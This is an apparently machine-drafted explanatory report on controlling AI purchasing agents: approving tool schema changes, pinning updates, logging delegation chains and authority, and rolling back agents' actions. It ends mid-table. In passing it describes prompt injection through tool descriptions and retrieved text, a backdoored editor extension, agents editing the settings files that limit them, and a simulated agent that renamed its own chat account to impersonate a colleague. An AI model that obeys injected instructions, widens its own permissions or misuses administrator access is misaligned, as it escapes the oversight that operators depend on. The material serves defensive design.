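Software developers usually ask whether an update is compatible, meaning that old calls still work. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, show that this is the wrong test for delegated authority. Let [*S*] be the set of calls that the old input schema accepts and [*S*′] the set that the new one accepts. The update is compatible if

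[*S*] ⊆ [*S*′]

Authority stays within its old bounds if the inclusion runs the other way for the arguments that matter:

π[*S*′] ⊆ π[*S*]

Here π keeps only the arguments that affect authority, such as the target of an action or the destination of data. Version 1.4 did not accept `save_card_details`. Version 1.5 accepts it as an optional true or false value, so the update is compatible but gives the agent a new power.

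Ameur and colleagues found a real example in Desktop Commander, a server that lets agents run commands on a computer. Version 0.1.35 added an argument that selects which program interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a company's rules about which commands are safe might not hold in a different interpreter.

Their own rule asks for consent when a schema might allow more than before, and accepts changes that only narrow it. They compared it with simpler rules on 604 releases from 39 server packages, published over 21 months:

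| Rule | Requests for fresh consent | Compatible widenings accepted silently |
|---|---|---|
| Ask after any change to the definition | 2,004 | 0 |
| Ask after any change to the input schema | 1,197 | 0 |
| Ask when the schema may allow more | 645 | 0 |
| Ask only when old calls may fail | 617 | 412 |

The third rule produces slightly more requests than the compatibility test but catches far more changes. It averages less than one request a month for each package, although the sample included at most 20 releases of each. Many requests would still concern trivial arguments. Three of the researchers judged the arguments by hand and found at least 76 compatible changes that added or widened an argument affecting authority. A company can reduce requests by exempting a list of harmless arguments, such as the number of results per page, but a mistake in that list would let through a change that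 widens authority.

The rule also ignores changes to descriptions, which is a weakness for agents because a description can contain a prompt injection. Of the 2,004 requests under the strictest rule, 807 concerned only descriptions or titles. Kraishan's scanner found no overt hidden instructions on any of 14,353 servers, so most of these edits are probably harmless. A company could have software screen new descriptions and send only suspicious ones to a person, but for a payment tool it's worth having someone read them all.

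Ameur and colleagues also surveyed eight products that connect to MCP servers or scan them. None of the six whose behaviour they could determine asks for approval again when a tool's schema widens. The gateway should therefore compare each tool with its approved version and hide a changed tool from the agent until someone has approved it.

The finance manager doesn't want the provider to keep the card. One solution is to approve version 1.5 with a rule that every call must include `save_card_details = false`. Banning the value "true" would be weaker, because the provider may apply its own default if the agent leaves the parameter out. Neither rule helps if version 1.5 saves the card regardless of the parameter. Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that none of the rules they compare works when a tool's behaviour changes but its schema stays the same.

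### The trial and the way back

A trial release catches common faults much better than rare ones. If a fault affects a share *p* of payments and the payments are independent, the chance of *n* payments without a fault is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 30 clean payments, a fault rate of nearly 10% is still plausible, and lowering that figure to 1% takes about 300 clean payments. A company that pays 30 invoices a month should therefore repeat several hundred old payments in the provider's test account before the trial.

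Even a long trial won't expose an attacker who waits, as the altered skills showed. Staff should also watch the steps after the payment. *MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* (2026) describes a schema change that breaks an agent's work but produces no error message until three stages later.

The company should decide in advance what would end the trial of version 1.5. A single saved card number would be enough reason to end it. To return to version 1.4, the company needs a stored copy of it and a provider that still accepts its calls. Going back won't delete any card number that version 1.5 has already saved, so the company would have to delete it separately.

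Restoring an earlier version of an agent may also bring back permissions that someone has since withdrawn. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) handles this by giving a restored agent only the authority found in both its saved state and the current grants. If the company removed supplier C in March, restoring February's agent would not bring supplier C back.

### Automatic updates or pinned versions

The Cursor incident is a reason to delay updates. Only people who installed or updated the extension during those 11 hours were at risk, so a company that delayed every release by two days would have avoided the altered version. But pinning can preserve a bad version. According to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026), version 2.1.314 replaced the altered extension. A company that had approved and pinned version 2.1.313 would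 have kept the backdoor until someone intervened.

A short delay would not have helped against the skill that went undetected for months. Delaying only helps if other people, such as early users or security firms, find the problem first. Each day of delay also leaves known flaws in the old version unfixed.

Pinning with a short delay is the better default for a tool that moves money. Ordinary updates might wait seven days. A security fix could skip the wait but would still need the hash check and the comparison of versions. Since an attacker can call any release urgent, the company should confirm the flaw in an advisory from a source other than the package. If the old version is dangerous and nobody can review the new one in time, the company can suspend the tool and have a person pay urgent invoices.

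Automatic updates are more reasonable for a tool that only reads public information and runs in an isolated environment without credentials than for one that can spend money. ESET, a security company, describes a skill that gives an agent a credit card with a spending allowance. The skill's author can change it at any time and redirect purchases.

### Who may change the rules

Anyone who can edit the policy can get around the checks on tools, so the people and agents that a rule restricts should not be able to change it alone. The purchasing manager may propose raising the monthly limit from €10,000 to €12,000, but the finance manager should have to agree before the decision point loads the new rule.

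Two-person approval is most useful for changes that widen an agent's authority. One person should be able to lower a limit or suspend an agent immediately, because waiting for a colleague could increase the loss. Requiring approval from two accounts also makes a stolen credential less useful, as long as the same person doesn't control both.

The second approver needs to see the effect of a change as well as the edited text. The company can run the old and new policies on last month's tool calls and list every call where the result differs. An edit meant to add supplier D should affect only orders to supplier D. If it also allows four orders that the budget rule used to block, the edit contains a mistake. The comparison can't cover situations that didn't arise last month, so the approver should add a few test calls that the new policy ought to block.

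Emergencies need a separate rule. Suppose a cooling pump fails on a Saturday and the replacement costs €3,000, but only €1,000 remains in the budget. The duty manager could be allowed to add €2,000 for that one order without a second approval. The increase should expire automatically after, say, 12 hours, because an emergency limit with no expiry time can easily become the normal one. A second person should review the increase on Monday.

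Agents should not be able to widen their own permissions. Zhang's system lets an agent load skills, write new tools and start other agents, but doing so doesn't give it more authority over existing resources. Operators can limit the agent's authority for each task, and approvals given during the task can't exceed that limit. Zhang recorded no unauthorised effects in tests on 33 tasks, but doesn't present this as a general rate.

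A limit on an agent's permissions offers little protection if the agent can edit the file that contains it. For example, Rapid7 described a 2026 flaw in which Cursor versions before 3.0.0 could run commands from a project's settings file without specific approval, and an agent could have created that file. In 2025, Check Point Research reported an earlier Cursor flaw that let someone change the command in an MCP configuration after the user had approved it. Cursor fixed it by asking for approval again after any change.

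The company should therefore keep policy files, approval settings and the gateway's code where the purchasing agent's account can't change them. The agent may still draft a rule change for two people to consider.

### Protocols and registries that nobody controls alone

The company can't decide by itself how MCP changes. Anyone who wants to retire a feature must submit a written proposal that gives the reasons and explains how users can move to a replacement. Before 2026 there was no standard notice period, and MCP's maintainers removed request batching in June 2025, three months after adding it.

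Model Context Protocol's lifecycle policy now requires at least twelve months' notice before a feature is removed, starting when a version that marks it as deprecated (due for removal) is released. The core maintainers can then remove the feature or leave it in place, and the lead maintainers have a veto. If a feature has a serious flaw that can only be fixed by removing it, the core maintainers may shorten the notice to ninety days, but only if someone has published a security advisory or documented real attacks.

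A feature that the maintainers marked as deprecated on 28 July 2026 could be removed on 28 July 2027 at the earliest, or on 26 October 2026 under the emergency rule. The emergency rule's 90 days give developers some time to adapt, but that is a long wait if attackers are already exploiting a flaw in the feature. The company needs to be able to block the feature at its own gateway in the meantime.

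Users may also miss the notice. Developers usually see a deprecation warning through their development kit. If a kit supports only the latest protocol version, a company that rarely updates could go directly from a version without the warning to one without the feature. The policy suggests that official kits support every version from at least the previous twelve months, but leaves that decision to a separate proposal. Model Context Protocol doesn't assign a new version number for compatible changes, so the company could miss those too, though this is a smaller problem. The company should record the date of the specification text it reviewed as well as the version.

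These rules cover the protocol, not the servers that use it, so a server's publisher can still remove a tool without notice. Tools built inside a company often have the same problem. Granados describes one with no recorded owner, deprecation notice or end date, and calls this missing lifecycle the most common failure in MCP systems that have been running for some time. A company could record all three in its tool inventory.

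Registries provide only limited protection. The MCP Registry removes malware, spam and servers that don't work, but it keeps servers with security vulnerabilities and leaves stricter selection to other registries. Removal changes a server's status to "deleted" but doesn't uninstall existing copies. The gateway should therefore check the status of every approved server daily and suspend any marked as deleted.

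A list of approved skills would protect a company better than a list of banned names, because an attacker can rename a banned skill. Snyk (2026) reports that a skill marketplace removed a malicious skill on 3 February 2026, and that the attacker returned with a renamed version later that day. A company can run its own small registry containing only the versions it has reviewed.

The company can negotiate better terms with a supplier than a public registry offers. They might agree on 60 days' notice before the ordering interface changes, with the old version available throughout. They might also let either side suspend the connection immediately if it finds a security problem.

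## Recording what was done and on whose authority

On 12 March, the gateway allowed the supplier sub-agent to order 40 bearings from supplier A for €2,400. In June, the finance manager asked why the company had bought them. By then the grant had expired, the ordering tool had a newer version and the sub-agent was no longer running, so the answer had to come from a record.

Ordinary software logs aren't enough to establish what an agent did and on whose authority. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that operational data can show how long a request took without showing what led the system to act. They want a record to show why the system acted; which source, model, memory, permission and tool it used; who approved the action; and what changed.

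### The record of one order

The entry for the bearings, with invented details, could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Human principal | The purchasing manager |
| Delegation chain | Manager, purchasing agent, supplier sub-agent, with an identifier for each grant |
| Grant | Parts from supplier A; €4,000; until 20 March; active at 10:42 on 12 March |
| Reason and sources | Repair job 5512; supplier A's quote of 11 March; no stored notes |
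| Policy version | Version 31 and its hash |
| Model and tool versions | The dated model version; ordering tool 2.3 and its hash |
| Arguments | 40 bearings; supplier A; maximum €2,400; main warehouse |
| Decision | Allowed; month's total rises from €7,000 to €9,400; no human approval needed |
| Effect | Supplier A accepted the order at €2,400 |
| Recovery | Cancellation tool, fixed fee, and the matching entry in the transaction log used for recovery |

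A reviewer who has the policy version and the month's total can check the decision by applying the same rules to the same facts. The "reason" field is the least reliable because the model usually supplies it. The gateway can confirm that repair job 5512 exists, but not that the job led the agent to place the order, so the record should label the reason as the agent's own account.

The gateway should write the entry from an account that no agent can use. Surapani and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. The gateway should record the decision before the order goes out and the effect when the supplier replies. If the software crashes in between, the log will show an order with an unknown result, which someone can investigate.

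Bucci and colleagues give a related reason to keep the decision point and the enforcement point separate. If one component does both jobs, a reviewer can't distinguish an authorised action from one that skipped the decision.

The log should also record refused requests. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that handles complaints to an Indian government department. One agent summarises an attachment containing an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. Another then tries to give an agent further down the chain the right to pay. The delegating agent doesn't have that right, so the software grants only the right to update the complaint's status. The log entry shows the requested and granted rights and marks the instruction as retrieved content. A request for a right that nobody in the chain holds suggests that the instruction came from outside, though a planning error could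 produce the same entry.

The mark is useful only if agents keep it with the instruction each time they summarise that instruction. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, neither MCP nor Agent2Agent (a protocol for communication between agents) carries this information, so the company has to add it to the messages itself.

### Why the acting agent's name is not enough

Suppose the log records only that the supplier sub-agent ordered 40 bearings. The instruction may have come from the purchasing manager, another manager who shares the sub-agent, or a hostile email. The sub-agent presents the same valid credential in all three cases, so the log entry is the same.

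Surapani and colleagues call this the attribution gap. They consider such an order more dangerous than one with no valid credential, because it passes every formal check and looks legitimate. A survey they cite suggests that most organisations have this gap somewhere in their systems.

Tallam observes that policy engines typically reduce a delegation chain to its most recent caller, discarding the rest before anyone can log it. Bucci and colleagues add that records can disappear when a short-lived sub-agent shuts down. An agent may also pass work to another program without logging the handoff, and the log then shows only permitted activity by a permitted agent.

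The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV model already provides a standard vocabulary for the missing links, including a relation called `actedOnBehalfOf`. It can record that the supplier sub-agent acted on behalf of the purchasing agent, which acted on behalf of the manager, so a reviewer can follow the links back to a person. Surapani and colleagues warn that a long task produces so many links that they become slow to search. One of their suggestions is to keep full detail for risky actions, such as orders and payments, and only summaries for the rest.

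### Binding the authorisation to the order

A log can contain both the grant and the order and still pair them wrongly. Bucci and colleagues describe a deployed system that signed the authorisation and the request as separate documents. With *G* for the grant and *R* for the request, it produced two signatures:

Sign(*G*) and Sign(*R*)

Both were valid, but nothing connected them. An attacker took a valid set of permissions and attached a different request to it. The fix was a single signature over both documents:

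Sign(*G*, *R*)

If anyone replaces either document, the signature no longer matches. Anyone entitled to check one document also has the other at hand.

The same attack could work on the purchasing agent's orders. Suppose the supplier sub-agent has a €200 grant for samples and a €4,000 grant for parts. With separate signatures, someone could take a €2,400 request that the sub-agent signed under the samples grant and present it with the parts grant. The joint signature should also cover the order number and the time, so nobody can submit the same pair twice.

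Surapani and colleagues distinguish proof that a key's holder signed from proof that a person understood and intended the result. The manager asked for the machine to be repaired, but a model chose the supplier and the quantity, which left no cryptographic evidence of what the manager wanted. They argue that more cryptography can't provide the second kind of proof. For costly orders, the practical solution is to have a person approve the exact order and to store that approval in the record.

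### When part of the chain is missing

Suppose an order passes through four handoffs, and each handoff keeps its record 98% of the time. If the losses are independent, the chance that the whole chain survives is

0.98⁴ ≈ 0.922

About 78 of every 1,000 orders would therefore have an incomplete chain. With eight handoffs, only 85% of chains would be complete. To keep 99% of four-handoff chains complete, each handoff would have to keep its record about 99.75% of the time.

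The calculation assumes that records are lost independently, which may not be true. If all four handoffs write to the same log server, one failure can remove all four records. More chains would then be complete at the same 98% rate, but every order handled during the failure would lose its records, and an attacker might choose that moment to act.

Other errors also compound in long chains. Darapaneni and colleagues assume an 8% chance at each handoff that an agent requests more authority than its delegator has. Without checks, 22.1% of three-handoff tasks and 48.7% of eight-handoff tasks would then end in an action outside the original authority. The 8% is only illustrative, but the rapid growth in risk is a good reason to keep chains short.

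The company can also send the chain along with the order. In Human Delegation Provenance, a protocol that Surapani and colleagues review, software records the person's authorisation at the start and each agent signs its own step. The gateway can then refuse an order with a missing step, so a lost record delays the purchase instead of letting it go through unexplained. But every agent in the chain has to use the protocol, which is hard to ensure when they run on different software.

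Tallam argues that even an incomplete chain can set a reliable limit on what the system was able to do. For example, if only the manager's grant survives, and the software enforced attenuation, the sub-agent can't have had authority to spend more than €10,000. Tallam's prototype reconstructed the evidence in every trial, but the trials tested Tallam's claims about the design, not its performance in a live agent system.

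### Hash chains, Merkle trees and witnesses

A hash chain makes later changes to the log visible. Software calculates a short code for each entry from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. A simplified version could multiply the previous code by 31, add the order's amount, divide by 997 and keep the remainder. Real systems use a cryptographic hash instead.

If the starting code is 1, the bearings give 31 × 1 + 2,400 = 2,431, which leaves a remainder of 437. Suppose two smaller orders follow, and someone later changes the first amount to €1,400:

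| Order | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1: €2,400, changed to €1,400 | 437 | 434 |
| 2: €350 | 936 | 843 |
| 3: €200 | 303 | 411 |

The change alters every later code, so anyone who kept the last code, 303, can detect it. The toy rule is too weak for real use, because changing the first amount to €1,403 would also give the code 437. With a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same code.

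Someone who controls the whole log can still change an entry and recalculate every code after it. The chain therefore works only if someone else holds a recent code.

Checking an entry against the last code also means recalculating every code in between. A Merkle tree is faster. Software hashes the entries, combines the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single code, the root, covers the whole log. If *h*₁ to *h*₄ are the hashes of four entries:

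root = H(H(*h*₁, *h*₂), H(*h*₃, *h*₄))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the company supplies the entry along with the codes *h*₄ and H(*h*₁, *h*₂). The other party calculates the root from these and compares it with a trusted copy. In a log of a million entries, a proof of this kind needs only 20 codes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

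Outside witnesses, such as the company's auditor and a public log service, provide the trusted copy. The company sends them each new root. Each witness checks that the new log only adds to the old one, then signs the root and stores it. The witnesses don't need to see the orders. If they compare their roots, they can also discover whether the company has shown them different versions of the log. Anyone who controls the log can still alter new entries until the next root goes out, so if roots go out hourly, an entry can be altered for up to an hour.

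These methods can prove that nobody altered or removed an entry after a witness signed the root, but not that the entry was true or that the log is complete. If supplier A's system confirms an order that its staff never received, the log will preserve a false confirmation. An order placed through the supplier's website would bypass the gateway and leave no entry. To find missing entries, the company has to compare the log with records that other parties write, such as bank statements and supplier invoices.

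### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

Even a complete record may not make the cause of a failure obvious. Suppose the bearings are the wrong size. The supplier sub-agent placed the order, but the stock sub-agent had supplied an outdated part number several steps earlier, and the purchasing agent had not checked it.

The decisive step is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. In this example, it is the stock sub-agent's answer if the right part number would have led to the right bearings. A person or a language model can look for the decisive step by reading the whole record at once, by going through it step by step, or by repeatedly splitting the record in half and keeping the half that contains the error.

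The search is easier if the software recorded causes as it ran. Surapani and colleagues describe a research system, the Provenance-Centric Agentic System, that records how each step depended on earlier ones. With such a record, an investigator could trace the order back to the outdated part number and rerun only the steps that depended on it. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish wrong answers that occur because the system failed to retrieve the right text from those that occur because the model misused the text after the system retrieved it.

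A language model can pick the wrong step, so its answer is only a suggestion about where to look first. An investigator can check the suggestion by correcting that step in a test environment and rerunning the task several times, because agents don't always behave the same way.

Identifying the decisive step also doesn't establish who was at fault. If the stock database contained the outdated part number, the stock sub-agent reported it correctly, and whoever should have updated the database is at fault.

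### Privacy, retention and access by outsiders

A complete log can contain employees' instructions, suppliers' messages, personal data and details of credentials. Surapani and colleagues warn that these contents make the log a valuable target. Darapaneni and colleagues describe companies that log everything for debugging, keep it indefinitely and then have to hand the logs over in a lawsuit.

Darapaneni and colleagues propose keeping the structure of each record longer than its content. The company would record which message an agent read but store only a hash of the text. It would keep the full text if someone stored, sent or relied on the agent's output, or if the system refused the action or sent it for review. For the purchasing agent, the rules might be:

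| Part of the record | Kept for | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Grants, versions, decisions and amounts | Seven years, with the accounts | Auditor and finance manager |
| Text that led to an order, refusal or review | One year, or until any dispute ends | Auditor, and the purchasing manager for that department's orders |
| Other text the agent read | 30 days | Auditor |
| Response times and errors | 30 days | Engineers |

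The periods are invented, and the company would have to check them against accounting and data protection law. Darapaneni and colleagues also recommend logging who reads the log.

Deleting text from a hash chain would normally break it. The company can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain. Darapaneni and colleagues would let hashes remain after an erasure request, but someone can recover some text, such as a telephone number, by hashing every possible value and looking for a match. The software should therefore add a secret random value to the text before hashing it, and delete that value along with the text.

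Outsiders rarely need the whole log. If supplier A questions the order for bearings, the company can send that one entry with its Merkle proof and keep its other purchases private. An auditor checking for missing orders needs much wider access.

When an order passes between companies, each company usually has only its own log. A shared order number and synchronised clocks make the logs easier to match, but Surapani and colleagues still list matching across organisations as an open problem. Bucci and colleagues add that an intact record can mislead a reader who uses words differently, so the record should state whose definition of "order" applies.

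### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems, and an agent that buys spare parts for a warehouse probably isn't one. Annex III lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. Surapani and colleagues point out that even a system in one of these fields may be exempt, for example if it performs a narrow procedural task, but never if it profiles people. An agent that ranks job applicants is much more likely to count as high-risk.

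*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results. It doesn't mention grants or delegation chains. Surapani and colleagues write that reconstructing the authorisation chain becomes a legal obligation for high-risk agents. This goes further than the article's wording, although it would be hard to trace such an agent's actions without the chain.

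These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, and the change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The current dates are:

| Date | High-risk systems |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |
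| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for systems intended for public authorities |

A system already on the market or in use when its date arrives is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must still meet the 2030 deadline.

The Act also requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19*). The same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. A deployer whose provider stores the logs should secure access to them by contract, because each party's duty covers only the logs under its own control.

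Companies still have little official guidance on how to comply. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems has appeared, and it covers quality management. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements, but no such standard is available for logging yet.

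Systems that delete records automatically also need a way to suspend deletion, because under the amended Act the EU's AI Office can order companies it supervises to retain any data it considers necessary to check their compliance.

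## Undoing what an agent has done

If the 40 bearings turn out to be the wrong size, the record of the order shows staff what to reverse. Restoring a saved copy of the agent won't reverse the order, because that copy doesn't contain the supplier's order book or the bank's accounts.

### The agent's own state and the state of the world

Zhai and colleagues divide what an agent changes into two layers. The agent's own state consists of its context, its beliefs and the information it has gathered. The state of the world consists of everything outside the agent that its actions have changed. Software can restore an earlier context by deleting the text that came after it, but whether it can restore the world depends on what the agent did.

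Cutting back an agent's context does not undo the changes the agent has made to other systems. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Cutting back its context would remove its false belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would still have the wrong name.

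Even the agent's own state can be hard to repair. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs. In about 35 of them, restoring the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough. In 56 others, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. An agent with long-term memory may also have copied the error into summaries, and deleting the original note doesn't remove the error from them.

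A company can reverse an agent's action in two basic ways. It can restore a snapshot, which writes back a saved copy of the earlier state. This suits files, databases and agent memory that the company controls. It can also take a compensating action, which is a new step that offsets the old one, such as cancelling a booking. This suits orders and payments, where another party keeps its own records.

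Researchers have paid little attention to rollback. Ding and colleagues found that only 27 of the 435 works in their survey of persistent agents exposed any rollback mechanism. That count combines three abilities: reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. They consider the last even rarer than 27 in 435. None of the works reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The shortage is probably real because, although the survey wasn't exhaustive, many of its searches specifically targeted rollback and related topics.

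### Sagas

Databases normally protect a group of changes with a transaction, which either completes as a whole or has no effect. Transactions work badly for long jobs. If one stayed open for two days while a supplier considered an order, it could block everyone else who needed the same records.

In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative called the saga. Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, summarise the idea. A saga splits a long job into small transactions, each with its own compensating action. If a later step fails, software compensates for the finished steps, usually starting with the newest. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't book a car, the sequence is:

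book flight → book hotel → car booking fails → cancel hotel → cancel flight

The disadvantage is that other people can see and act on the intermediate results. The hotel may have turned away another guest before the cancellation arrived.

A programmer who knows a job's steps in advance can write the compensating actions for each path through it. An agent chooses each step as it goes, so nobody can list all the paths beforehand.

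### Robust Agent Compensation, step by step

RAC, which Perera and colleagues presented in May 2026, builds the recovery sequence from what the agent has actually done. It sits between the agent and its tools and can work without changes to the agent's code:

1. Log. Before each tool call, the software writes the tool and its arguments to a permanent log and marks the call as pending. Afterwards it marks the call as completed or failed.
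2. Retry. If a call fails for a reason that may pass, such as an overloaded server, the software waits and tries again.
3. Find an alternative. If retrying doesn't work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
4. Work out the order. If there is no alternative, the software uses the log to reconstruct which calls depended on which. It then reverses them, so that it undoes each dependent call before the call it relied on.
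5. Compensate. For each call, the software finds the compensating tool and fills in its arguments from the original call, such as a booking reference.
6. Report. The software adds the failure and the compensations to the agent's context, so that the agent can plan from there. If a compensation fails, the software reports the error to the user.

Developers can specify compensating tools in the agent's settings. A tool's publisher can also name one in an annotation that RAC adds to MCP, for example `cancel_flight` for `book_flight`. If neither has named one, a language model chooses the tool and works out its arguments.

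The recovery that Perera and colleagues describe as deterministic is only partly so. Fixed code determines when to roll back and in what order, but a language model may choose the alternative tool, the compensating action and its inputs. An operator should therefore specify the compensating action for every tool that spends money. Retries, alternatives and compensating actions should also pass through the same enforcement point as the agent's own calls, because the alternative to a failed order could be an order from an unapproved supplier.

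### RAC compared with SagaLLM and STRATUS

In SagaLLM, a 2025 system, a language model plans the whole job and turns the plan into code, with a compensation for each operation. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations from newest to oldest, and the model plans again.

STRATUS, another 2025 system, repairs faults in cloud services. It checks the service after each group of changes and undoes them if they have made things worse. This approach needs a good way to tell whether the service has got worse, and commands that software can reverse, so it suits changes to server settings better than purchases.

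Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and a plain agent, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and running each problem three times. The first three rows come from tau-squared-bench. The last three are new tasks with failures that the instructions didn't mention:

| Task | Success: plain agent | Success: SagaLLM | Success: RAC | Tokens: SagaLLM / RAC | Seconds: SagaLLM / RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
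| Airline | 82% | 97% | 97% | 80,000 / 77,000 | 76 / 50 |
| Retail | 90% | 98% | 100% | 71,000 / 66,000 | 65 / 22 |
| Telecom | 45% | 100% | 99% | 100,000 / 176,000 | 32 / 58 |
| Schedule work on machines that fail briefly | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 71,000 / 9,000 | 532 / 18 |
| Schedule work on machines that stay broken | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 80,000 / 76,000 | 202 / 58 |
| Book three flights when the third always fails | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 95,000 / 189,000 | 173 / 74 |

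Perera and colleagues put RAC's advantage on complex problems at 1.5 to 8 times or more, in both delay and tokens. But RAC used almost twice as many tokens as SagaLLM on the telecom tasks and the three flights, and it was also slower on telecom. They suggest that RAC took more time and tokens on telecom because it completed the tasks, while the other systems mostly handed them to a person, which the benchmark also accepts.

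RAC's advantage over SagaLLM was larger on five planning tasks from another benchmark, REALM-Bench, where SagaLLM used 1.7 to 26 times as many tokens. But the plain agent also solved all five tasks in every run, and it used fewer tokens than RAC on three of them. These results show that SagaLLM's planning uses a lot of tokens, but they don't show that the agent needed a recovery system.

The comparison with SagaLLM is also uncertain because Perera and colleagues tested their own repaired version of it. They couldn't get the published code to work, so they fixed it by following the original paper.

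The three-flight booking is the clearest test of compensation because the agent has to cancel two successful bookings. RAC succeeded in two of three runs with Gemini and in none with the stronger GPT-5.4. Three runs are too few for a reliable success rate, but a company shouldn't assume that a stronger model will recover better.

Automatic recovery also needs a limit. When Perera and colleagues removed SagaLLM's limits for the task with permanently broken machines, it replanned ten times, used 5 million tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which could have been a cancellation with a real supplier.

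### Four purchasing actions to undo

Suppose that by 14 March, the company discovers that the bearings order used an outdated part number. The agents have already done four things:

- With a manager's approval, the supplier sub-agent emailed supplier A a drawing of the machine.
- The same sub-agent ordered 40 bearings.
- The stock sub-agent added 40 bearings to the deliveries due.
- The payment sub-agent paid €2,400 in advance, after the finance manager approved the payment.

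Supplier A charges €60 for a cancellation. The company can recover some of this:

| Action | How to undo it | What comes back | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock edit | Subtract 40 from the deliveries due | The exact earlier figure, if nobody else has changed it | Any decisions that relied on the wrong figure |
| Order | Cancel it | The company no longer has to take the bearings | The €60 fee |
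| Payment | Ask supplier A for a refund | €2,340 after the fee | The use of the money until the refund arrives |
| Emailed drawing | Ask supplier A to delete it | Nothing the company can confirm | Confidentiality |

Once the agent has placed the order, using a better model won't avoid the €60. The company can reduce that cost only before ordering, by negotiating better terms or choosing another supplier.

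Zhai and colleagues list a sent email as compensable because the sender can issue a correction. They are right about an email that gives the wrong delivery date, but not about the drawing, because a second email can't make the supplier forget it.

RAC's reverse sequence isn't ideal here either. The payment depended on the order, so the software would request the refund first, and Supplier A might reply that the order is still valid and the money is due. The company should cancel the order and request the refund in the same message, and write this exception into the compensation instructions.

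The cancellation also needs authority. If nobody notices the mistake until 25 March, the sub-agent's grant will have expired and the decision point should refuse its request to cancel. Ding and colleagues found no benchmark that tests recovery after the original authority has lapsed. One solution is for the purchasing manager to hold a separate recovery grant that allows cancellations but not new orders.

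### When no compensation exists

RAC treats a tool with no known compensation as if it had no side effects. It would therefore skip the emailed drawing during a rollback, although that is the one effect the company can't reverse.

Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. They point out that no compensation system can help with an action that has no compensation, such as a command that prints text, and that raising an error each time would interrupt harmless work.

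Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry allows a rough estimate of how often RAC's assumption would be wrong. It lists 333 harmless tools and 154 hard-to-recover or irreversible ones. If none of these 487 tools has an automatic compensation, the assumption would fail for 32% of them. Even a much lower rate would be too high for a system that is supposed to leave no side effects.

The software can avoid the problem without interrupting the agent. During a rollback, it should skip only calls to tools that the company's inventory lists as changing nothing. It should mark any other call that has no compensating action as unresolved and send a list of these calls to a person. The agent could still print text freely, and the purchasing manager would learn that supplier A has the drawing.

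### Restoring old state can erase later work

Restoring even a perfect copy of the earlier state can cause damage if someone has worked on the data since. In November 2026, Waghmare and Sufi tested this with files, Git and SQLite.

For the files, they let an agent's edit stand while a colleague made a later change, and then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four test files:

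| Later change | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if the file hasn't changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Makes no change | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| The same line | Erases the colleague's work | Makes no change | Makes no change |

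The merge compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file. If the agent and someone else have changed the same line, software can't determine which parts to keep, so a person has to decide.

Git stores a project's history as a series of saved changes called commits. In one test, a colleague added a commit after the agent's. The undo command removed the newest commit from the current history, so the colleague's commit was removed and the agent's was kept, though the colleague's file stayed on disk. Checking first that the agent's commit was still the newest prevented this mistake. In another test, undoing a commit during a merge restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was in progress.

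SQLite, a small database system, produced a less obvious failure. The agent created a table, and a later writer added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action returned the database to its earlier state but also erased the new row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have reported a complete success.

SQLite's own rollback command didn't help with an agent's update, because the tool had already made the update permanent. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old value and wrote it back only if the agent's value was still there. For a stock record where the agent changed the deliveries due from 20 to 60, the command would be:

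```
UPDATE stock
SET due = 20
WHERE part = 'bearing'
  AND due = 60
```

If a colleague has since changed the figure to 70, the command does nothing and the 70 stays. These were small tests on invented data, and the later changes arrived one at a time. They don't show what happens if someone saves a change during the recovery.

### Several agents working on the same data

The guarded command protects the later figure but leaves the agent's mistake in place. Suppose another agent had correctly added a delivery of 10 bearings:

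| Step | Deliveries due |
|---|---|
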